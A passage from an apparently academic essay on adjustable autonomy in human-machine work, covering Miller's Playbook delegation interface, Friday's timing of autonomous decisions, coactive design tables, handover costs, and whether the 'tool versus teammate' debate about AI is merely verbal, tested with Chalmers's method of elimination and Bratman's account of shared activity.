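Christopher Miller, of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, borrowed another approach from sports. A coach calls a play that the whole team has practised instead of directing each player's every step. According to Miller (2002), a play defines a goal and an acceptable set of behaviours for each player. He and his colleagues used this idea in Playbook, a system through which an operator commands unmanned vehicles.

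Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a mission leader planning an attack by combat drones on an enemy airfield. The leader selects a play called "Airfield Denial". In Playbook, this play already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing air defences first. The leader must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a meeting point. The planning software can then complete the rest, so as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The leader can also specify any part of the play in detail, including whether the aircraft fly in formation. The software must report impossible instructions, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

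Miller distinguished five ways to delegate, each with its own duty for the machine. The table applies them to the search drone.

| What the operator gives | Example | What the drone must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find the missing boat | Reach the goal by any means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Search the harbour, then the inlet, then the bay | Follow the plan whatever the result, or report that it can't |
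| Something to avoid | Don't cross the shipping channel | Avoid it if possible, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | Search the inlet before dark | Include it if possible, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Covering the area matters more than saving fuel | Choose whatever scores best on those priorities |

Miller called the last of these "policy". In his usage, a policy specifies what is better or worse, whereas a KAoS policy specifies what is allowed. The difference matters when an operator is absent. A drone that has only priorities can trade one against another, so it might keep flying with very little fuel to search one more bay. A rule against flying with less than a quarter of a tank would prevent this, however promising the bay looked.

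Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* that real-time supervision of machines is rarely as flexible as delegation between people. They listed possible benefits of more flexibility, including better situation awareness, more balanced workload and better performance.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in three experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of the same size. They could call plays, steer robots by setting points on a map, or do both.

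- In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the rate of successful missions and shortened them when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend.
- In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload.
- In the third, the researchers compared eight interfaces. Flexible ones gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

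The results support letting the operator choose how closely to control the machines, but only up to a point, because choosing also takes attention and an operator with eight robots may have none to spare. This limit is serious because supporters often justify delegation as a way for one person to command many vehicles.

The military funded some of this work. Miller's group refined Playbook for a programme on controlling teams of unmanned vehicles run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The group and its partners also built prototypes for combat drones, small ground robots and mixed groups of vehicles. These were research systems, and the plays described in *Delegation Architectures* were for planning a mission on the ground before it began. Experience at NASA suggests that plays alone may not be enough. After several NASA projects had trouble with human-machine interaction, engineers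 added an adjustable autonomy interface to a robot control system called 3T. According to Scerri and colleagues, that experience showed that people needed to intervene at every layer, from overall planning to the detailed control of motors and valves.

### Designing the relationship

Playbook and Friday both start from the question of who should do a task. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that this question leaves out much of what makes people and robots work well together. Two people playing a duet, for example, divide the notes but also have to listen and adjust to each other. The researchers had worked extensively on adjustable autonomy and found that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when. Changing one robot's autonomy also affects everyone who depends on it, often in ways that are hard to predict.

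Their alternative starts by separating hard interdependence, where one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft interdependence, where one party could do the job alone but does it better with help. Soft help includes warning someone to watch their step or mentioning that it has started to rain. They observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage this kind of help.

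To find these opportunities, a designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. Each row lists a step in the task and the ability it needs. In one column, the designer rates how well the main performer can do the step, and in others, how much each teammate could help. Suppose a robot has to fetch a crate of coffee mugs from a storeroom. This example combines several robot abilities mentioned by Johnson and colleagues into one task.

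| Step | Robot as performer | Person as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the storeroom | Green: it can do this alone | Green: the person can suggest a shorter way |
| Open the door | Red: it has no means to do this | The person has to do this step instead |
| Recognise the right mugs | Yellow: it sometimes makes mistakes | Yellow: the person can check the camera picture |
| Lift a 60-pound crate | Orange: it can lift only 50 pounds | Orange: the person has to take some of the weight |

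In the performer column, the colours run from green for full ability to red for none. In the supporter column, red means that no help is possible, orange that help is necessary, yellow that it makes the result more reliable, and green that it makes the work more efficient. The designer also fills in versions with the roles reversed, such as one in which the person carries the crate and the robot finds the route.

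Each useful pair of cells then becomes a design requirement. To check the mugs, the person needs to see the camera picture, know that the robot is waiting for an answer, and have a way to correct the robot. Johnson and colleagues grouped such requirements under observability, predictability and directability, and required only enough of each to support the relationships the designer has chosen. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They also pointed out that help creates new needs. A guide dog compensates for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner has to tell it where to go.

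A table like this would have exposed one of Friday's early faults, because its "person" column would have shown that users often did not answer. The designer would still need something like the stopping rule to decide how long Friday should wait.

Johnson and colleagues applied their method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams from eight countries competed on three simulated disaster tasks. Johnson (2016) also cited the method's use with drones and in the later DARPA Robotics Challenge. Competitions test whether a complete system works under pressure, but the teams differed in programmers, software and practice as well as in design method, so a team's score cannot show how much the table contributed.

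### The cost of changing hands

Advocates of adjustable autonomy can claim a middle path only if changing the setting does more good than harm. One harm is disruption. Friday's colleagues had to rearrange their plans whenever a meeting moved, and each further delay annoyed them more than the last, so the revised system prohibited a fourth postponement. The small rise in workload in the capture-the-flag experiments is a similar harm, but it falls on the operator.

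A more serious problem arises when a person has to take over work that a machine has been doing. In *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Parasuraman and Miller (2006) warned that automation can increase workload and reduce people's awareness of the situation. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to build up that awareness, and adjustable autonomy may require people to rebuild it several times in a shift.

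Automated driving has the same difficulty. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung, et al., 2024) discusses automated cars using a scale on which a level 3 car monitors the road, but the driver must still be ready to take over when prompted.

The stopping rule assumes that the person's decision is as good at the start as it is later. Scerri and colleagues let quality change with time in their general model, but in the working system they assumed that a user's answer was correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether the user will attend her own meeting, since nobody knows better. It is less reasonable for a drone operator who needs time to catch up after an hour on something else. Suppose her decision would be worth 3 points in the first minute after a handover and 10 after she has studied the map for five minutes. If the drone must turn within a minute, the agent's decision,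 worth 6, is better than hers, even though she would decide better than the agent if she had five minutes.

A designer can reduce this problem by having the system hand over control earlier. The drone could warn the operator when the storm is still ten minutes away, or circle at a safe distance while she catches up. Circling serves the same purpose as postponing a meeting. Scerri and colleagues found that a delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low, because a quick answer makes the delay unnecessary and an absent user will not answer anyway.

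A machine with more autonomy can also cope better with a distracted supervisor. Goodrich and colleagues tested four control systems for robots, and the systems with more autonomy lost less performance when their operator neglected them. But an operator who can safely neglect a robot for longer will also know less about what it is doing when she has to intervene.

### Cases that the rules miss

Written rules make a machine easier to predict, but they can't cover everything. The drone was allowed to make short detours on the assumption that its list of search areas was right. If the list is out of date, as in the earlier case of the life raft, the drone can obey every rule while searching the wrong water. A rule that only counts skipped areas will not reveal the mistake.

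The coastguard also has to decide what happens when no rule applies. A drone that is forbidden to act by default may stop and wait in a situation where any operator would have let it proceed, while one that is permitted to act by default may do something that nobody thought to prohibit. Forbidding is the safer default when the drone can circle harmlessly, but a drone that is about to run out of fuel cannot wait safely.

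People also write fewer rules than a machine would need. Scerri and colleagues combined the rules of all Friday's users and got only ten, which was still more than any one user was able or willing to write. These rules removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations Friday had to plan for but still left it many possible strategies. Miller proposed that supervisors state priorities, partly because they often have to give instructions long before anyone can know the circumstances. Priorities cover unforeseen cases better than prohibitions do, but they require the machine to use the kind of judgment that rules were supposed to limit.

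Rules can also go out of date because the machine improves. Chignell and colleagues compared an AI model to a new employee, whom a manager supervises closely at first and trusts with more work as the employee shows skill. They expect a model's ability at a task to rise while people's ability stays roughly flat, and predict a "zone of uncertainty" during the transition, when it is hard to tell whether the person or the model should do a task. In that zone, an old rule requiring approval may waste the operator's time, but removing it too soon may let errors through. Their account is a hypothesis, and AI does not always improve evenly, as the update in Marvin's game showed.

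### Whether both camps can claim it

Researchers on the teaming side claim adjustable autonomy as part of their approach. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues listed it with supervisory control among the ways to design more team-like cooperation. They wanted machines to function less like tools and more like teammates. But the subtitle of *Delegation Architectures* refers to keeping operators in charge, and Miller's supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the work and the authority that goes with it. Shneiderman could therefore describe a play with adjustable limits as a supertool.

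Both descriptions fit as long as the operator changes the setting or has approved the rule that changes it. They conflict when the machine raises its own autonomy. Friday did this whenever its user didn't answer, at a time it calculated rather than one the user chose. A teaming researcher could say that a good colleague who gets no reply also has to use judgment. Shneiderman allows overrides that people can understand and predict, so he could accept a drone that acts alone after eight minutes of silence if the operator set that limit, or could see the countdown and stop it. He would have more reason to object if the drone calculated a different limit each time and the operator learned of it only when the drone turned.

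## Whether the dispute is about more than words

Shneiderman and a teaming researcher could argue about how long that drone should wait even if neither used the words "tool" or "teammate". It is less clear what would be left of some of their other arguments without those words.

### A test for verbal disputes

A dispute is verbal when two people agree about the facts and disagree only about how to describe them. The philosopher William James gave a well-known example. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side, and some people argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. The argument ends once they all say whether "going round" the squirrel means being on each of those four sides of it or getting behind it.

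In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test called the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the contested word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that captures part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. Otherwise, it is probably verbal.

A dispute is about more than words if the two sides would still disagree after they stopped using the disputed word. For example, people arguing about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. An argument about whether Pluto is a planet may be only about the word, since both sides may agree about everything else.

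Chalmers suggested banning close synonyms as well and repeating the test if a replacement word causes the same trouble. He also pointed out that a dispute can be verbal for one pair of people and not for another. The test can fail when a word is so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without it.

### One drone, two descriptions

For the search drone, the ban has to cover "supertool", "partner" and "colleague" as well as "tool" and "teammate". Suppose the routing software follows the coastguard's rules. It makes short detours without approval if they skip no search area, and reports them. It waits for the operator's approval before making any other detour. She can cancel any turn, and a log records what she saw and pressed. The table shows what each side would probably still say, judging by its published views.

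| Question | A teaming researcher | Shneiderman |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the search? | The people who run it | The people who run it |
| Should the operator see each detour and be able to cancel it? | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses the search areas? | The operator and her superiors | The operator and her superiors |
| If she doesn't answer, may the software calculate how long to wait? | Often | Only if she can predict the result |
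| Should it discuss routes in ordinary language? | Yes, where that helps them coordinate | Rarely, because a map shows more |
| Should designers start from studies of human crews? | Yes | No, from what computers do well |
| What should the coastguard pay for next? | Software that can tell when she is busy | Better displays, controls and records |

The first three rows show that much of the dispute is about words. Both sides are describing the same software, which one can call a teammate because it has its own role and the other can call a supertool because it waits for approval.

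Researchers have come close to saying this themselves. In July 2023, James McCarthy put the question to an online group of human factors specialists in *Tools or Teammates?*. Wei Xu, who has worked with Shneiderman to promote human-centered AI, replied that a machine teammate need not be a leader, and Nancy Cooke quoted an article of hers that made the same point. The handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* recommends AI that acts as a "supportive collaborator" while people set the goals and make the final decisions.

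Chalmers also suggested giving each meaning of a word its own number. "Teammate 1" could be Cooke's meaning, a member of an interdependent group with a common goal and different roles. "Teammate 2" could be a being of similar status to a person, which is what Evans, Robbins and Bryson feared the word suggests. Both camps could accept that the drone is a teammate 1 but not a teammate 2. But Cooke's meaning may be too broad. Christopher Miller, who agreed with her that machines can be teammates, told the group that a lever also seems to meet the definition.

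The test also separates good arguments from weak ones. Mica Endsley, who led the National Academies study, gave the group three reasons why her committee had kept the idea of a team. One was that people and AI working together meet the definition of a team, which no longer matters once the word is banned. The other two don't depend on the word. The committee thought that the idea encourages designs in which people and machines back each other up, and that more capable machines need more coordination with people. Researchers could test either claim.

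### Initiative

*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI that supports decisions. It found that current systems are largely passive, and concluded that an active teammate would have to negotiate authority with people as the work goes on. The handbook chapter says that people must keep "ultimate decision rights". These positions would still differ if neither used the word "teammate". Under the first, the operator and the software might settle during the flight who decides about the inlet, whereas under the second, that decision is hers from the start.

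An experiment could settle part of this. Operators would fly the same simulated searches with two versions of the software, one that waits as long as the operator has told it to and one that calculates how long to wait. Some searches would need to include an unexpected event, since that is when initiative should help most. Researchers would record how soon each version found the boat and occasionally pause the simulation to ask the operator what the drone would do next.

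If the second version found boats sooner and operators could predict it just as well, Shneiderman would lose much of his practical objection. If operators lost track of what it was doing, the case for more initiative would be weaker. But neither result would change the mind of someone who believes that only a person should decide to leave an inlet unsearched, because that belief is about who ought to make the choice.

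### Conversation

Oren Etzioni told Communications of the ACM that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas only a machine's answers matter. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University made nearly the opposite point in the discussion that McCarthy started. He argued that any machine that draws conclusions from data affects how its users think, for example by making some events easier to notice and others harder. Calling the machine a tool, he said, hides this effect. If Rayo is right, the form of an answer matters as well as its accuracy.

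That still leaves open whether the answer should come as conversation. Miller thought that people regularly treat complex machines as they treat one another, and that designers might as well plan for it. But Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University wrote that the impression of a humanlike mind disappears as soon as a machine does something mindless, and she worried that humanlike machines might lead people to treat human teammates more rudely. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, which may weaken her first point but not her second. Samu and colleagues described a "fluency trap", in which fluent output increases trust without improving decisions.

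Researchers could settle this by giving two groups of operators the same routes for several months, one group through conversation and the other through a map with controls. They would need to count the bad detours each group approved and the good ones it rejected, and watch how the operators treated one another. A one-afternoon trial would show little, because the novelty would not have worn off and the operators would have seen few mistakes.

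### Whether findings about human teams transfer

If a machine can be a member of a team, researchers can reuse decades of work on how people form teams, train together and share information. Cooke's article gave this as an advantage of calling machines teammates, though it also suggested thinking of them as "members of another species". Whether findings about human teams also hold for teams that include machines is a factual question.

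Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, give reasons for caution. They searched for papers on human-AI teams published before April 2025. At one stage they removed 111 of 252 papers because those papers used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing how the team worked. They ended with 54 experiments from 53 papers.

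Hughes and Habli classified each experiment by how team members depended on one another, whether they could do one another's jobs, who led, and how messages passed between them. These categories allow 96 combinations. They named the five combinations that occurred in at least three experiments: AI Assistant, Ad-hoc Dependency, Ad-hoc Forced Dependency, Paired Equanimity and Group Equanimity. Eight experiments each had a combination that no other experiment shared.

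The typical experiment had little in common with a flight crew. In 34 of the papers, one person worked with one AI, which Carter-Browne and colleagues would call a pair, not a team. The AI advised others in 32 experiments and managed others in 2, while the people managed in 20 and advised in 4. Many of the tasks were games or involved sorting objects into classes.

Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer reliably between such different arrangements. If so, findings from surgical or flight crews may not transfer to all of these arrangements either. Their classification is limited, though, because one researcher did the coding and the search phrase could have missed work published under "human-autonomy teaming", the usual term in aviation and defense.

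A better test would check whether one finding about human teams holds in each type. For example, good human crews tend to send information before anyone asks for it. Researchers could have an AI do this in a group that plans together and in a pair where the AI only recommends a label. If this helped the group but not the pair, designers would know when to borrow from research on human crews.

### Where the money goes

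Xu told McCarthy's group that a section of the US government's 2023 plan for AI research calls for work on human-AI teaming. The French defense procurement agency, DGA, sponsored a teaming project called MOHICAN, which Guy Boy described in a workshop paper, *Is the Machine a Partner or a Tool?* (2022).

Boy, an engineer, distinguishes rigid automation from flexible autonomy. Written procedures and automated machines suit situations that people have foreseen. He calls procedures the "automation of people", because a pilot following a checklist also carries out fixed steps. In unforeseen situations, people and machines must solve the problem together, and each needs some autonomy. On this view, whether to build something more like a partner depends largely on how much the designers can anticipate.

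In MOHICAN, pilots worked with a virtual assistant in a simulated fighter cockpit. To study trust, the researchers recorded, among other things, which of the assistant's information the pilots acted on, which they checked (measured with an eye tracker), and how often the assistant malfunctioned. To study collaboration, they asked about the quality of its feedback and whether it made the work easier. An engineer could use nearly all of these measures to assess a new radar display. Funding for "teaming" can therefore support research that Shneiderman would find useful.

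The choice is harder when the budget will cover either software that estimates a pilot's workload or better controls and recorders, but not both. A funding agency could learn more by giving two groups the same job and budget and comparing the finished systems in use. It could also check how many of its past projects produced equipment that people still operate. The names of funding programs may matter too, because researchers have a reason to describe their work in the agency's terms.

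### Doing something together

The two camps could agree on all these practical matters and still ask whether the operator and the software search together or just work side by side. Two strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not taking a walk together. The philosopher Michael Bratman (2008) used an example like this to show that coordination alone is not enough for acting together.

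Bratman's account of "shared cooperative activity", first published in 1992, describes what else is involved. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises its main features, and *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists conditions from a later version. The table combines the two, with two people painting a house as the example.

| Condition | Two people painting a house | The routing software |
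|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Each wants the two of them to paint it | It has a list of areas to search |
| Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention | Neither plans to trick or force the other | It has no representation of what the operator intends |
| Their plans for the parts fit together | They agree on one colour | It accepts her changes, but she does all the adjusting of goals |
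| Each is committed to helping the other | One holds the ladder for the other | It would not notice that she needed help |
| Each would give up the plan if the other did | If one drops out, so does the other | It would keep working through the list |
| Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows | They have talked about it | It has no knowledge of her state of mind |

The fifth condition is also called interdependence, but it concerns intentions rather than work. Although the operator and the software need each other to do the search, the software's "intention" to search doesn't depend on hers.

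An agent built on a language model could do better by describing the operator's plan, changing its own when she changes hers, and offering to send the second drone to the inlet. If an intention is a lasting state that guides planning and rules out conflicting plans, such an agent might have one for the length of a task. If an intention also requires caring whether the plan succeeds, the agent's behaviour would not show whether it had one.

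Chalmers's test helps here too. We can drop the word "intention" and ask whether the agent notices when the operator changes her plan without saying so, and whether it will give up part of its own job to help with hers. Experiments can answer both questions. If someone still insists that the agent doesn't really intend anything, the disagreement may be verbal, or "intention" may be one of the basic words that the test can't remove.

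A machine that fails Bratman's conditions could still be a partner, because he offered them as sufficient for acting together and there could be other ways to do it. The conditions may also be too demanding for a search dog, which probably has no intentions about its handler's intentions. If so, anyone who counts the dog as a team member can't use them to exclude the drone.

Other philosophers set different conditions. Blomberg argues that people can cooperate intentionally without higher-order intentions (intentions about one another's intentions). A machine could meet this standard more easily, though it would still have to act intentionally. Margaret Gilbert's standard may be harder to meet. She holds that people who act together make a joint commitment, which entitles each to hold the other to account. The operator can complain about the software, but she has no standing to rebuke it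 because it has no obligation to her.

### A matter of degree

*From Teams to Teamness* (2024), which Cooke wrote with colleagues and quoted to the group, treats teamness as a matter of degree. Chalmers gives the example of two people who agree on a man's exact height but argue about whether he is tall. If teamness varies as height does, asking whether the drone is a teammate may be much like asking whether that man is tall. Researchers could instead measure how much the drone and its operator depend on each other, or how well each adjusts to the other. Combining these measures into a single score would be misleading, as a single level of automation was, because the drone might rate high on mutual dependence and low on adjustment.

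The debate has begun to shift from how people should view AI to how engineers should design it. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* is a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, published online in June 2025 and in the June 2026 issue. Its abstract describes a debate over whether people should view an AI system as a tool or a teammate, which could turn out to be a dispute about words. The question in the title is about design, and it allows for degrees. Engineers can ask it without using the words "tool" or "teammate", for example by asking whether to give a drone more initiative or its operator more controls.

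### Why the word can still matter

Chalmers distinguished verbal disputes from merely verbal ones. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be partly a question about a word, but the answer can change what people think of the act. A court may also have to settle what a word means before it can apply a law. Suppose a coastguard rule says that two crew members must confirm any change to the search area. If the software counts as a crew member, the operator can change the area with its agreement, but otherwise she has to find another person.

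Even without such a rule, labels may affect what people think of a machine and how well they check its work, as the experiments with "teammate" and "employee" suggested. Harris-Watson told Purdue University that such terms could also backfire if employees resisted the technology or felt devalued by the organisation, which might make them less committed.

Wood makes a related point about trust. We trust an extension of ourselves differently from someone who works beside us, so a metaphor can affect what kind of trust people think is appropriate. A soldier who regards a targeting system as part of her equipment may ask only whether it works, but if she sees it as a separate agent, she has a reason to watch what it does.

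Tong says that the choice between tool and colleague is "not merely a semantic difference" but a choice of architecture. In Tong's account, people interact with a colleague but work inside a tool, as they do with a program's windows and menus. An engineer can describe a conversational agent and a graphical interface without using the words "tool" or "colleague", so the test partly supports Tong. But one product can contain both, such as a map with a chat window beside it, without being a compromise between two theories.

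Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University told McCarthy's group that "tool" and "teammate" are not very helpful labels because what matters is people's mental model of the machine. He gave the example of an instrument that a non-musician would call a guitar but his son would call a Gibson ES-335, built for the blues. Another musician would know from the more exact name what to do with it.

For the drone, a more exact label might be "plans routes, makes short detours alone, asks about the rest". This would give a new operator more information than "tool" or "teammate" does, without suggesting that the software has feelings or shares the blame. The label would need changing whenever the developer changed the rules, whereas "teammate" could stay on the screen through every update and give the operator no hint of the change.
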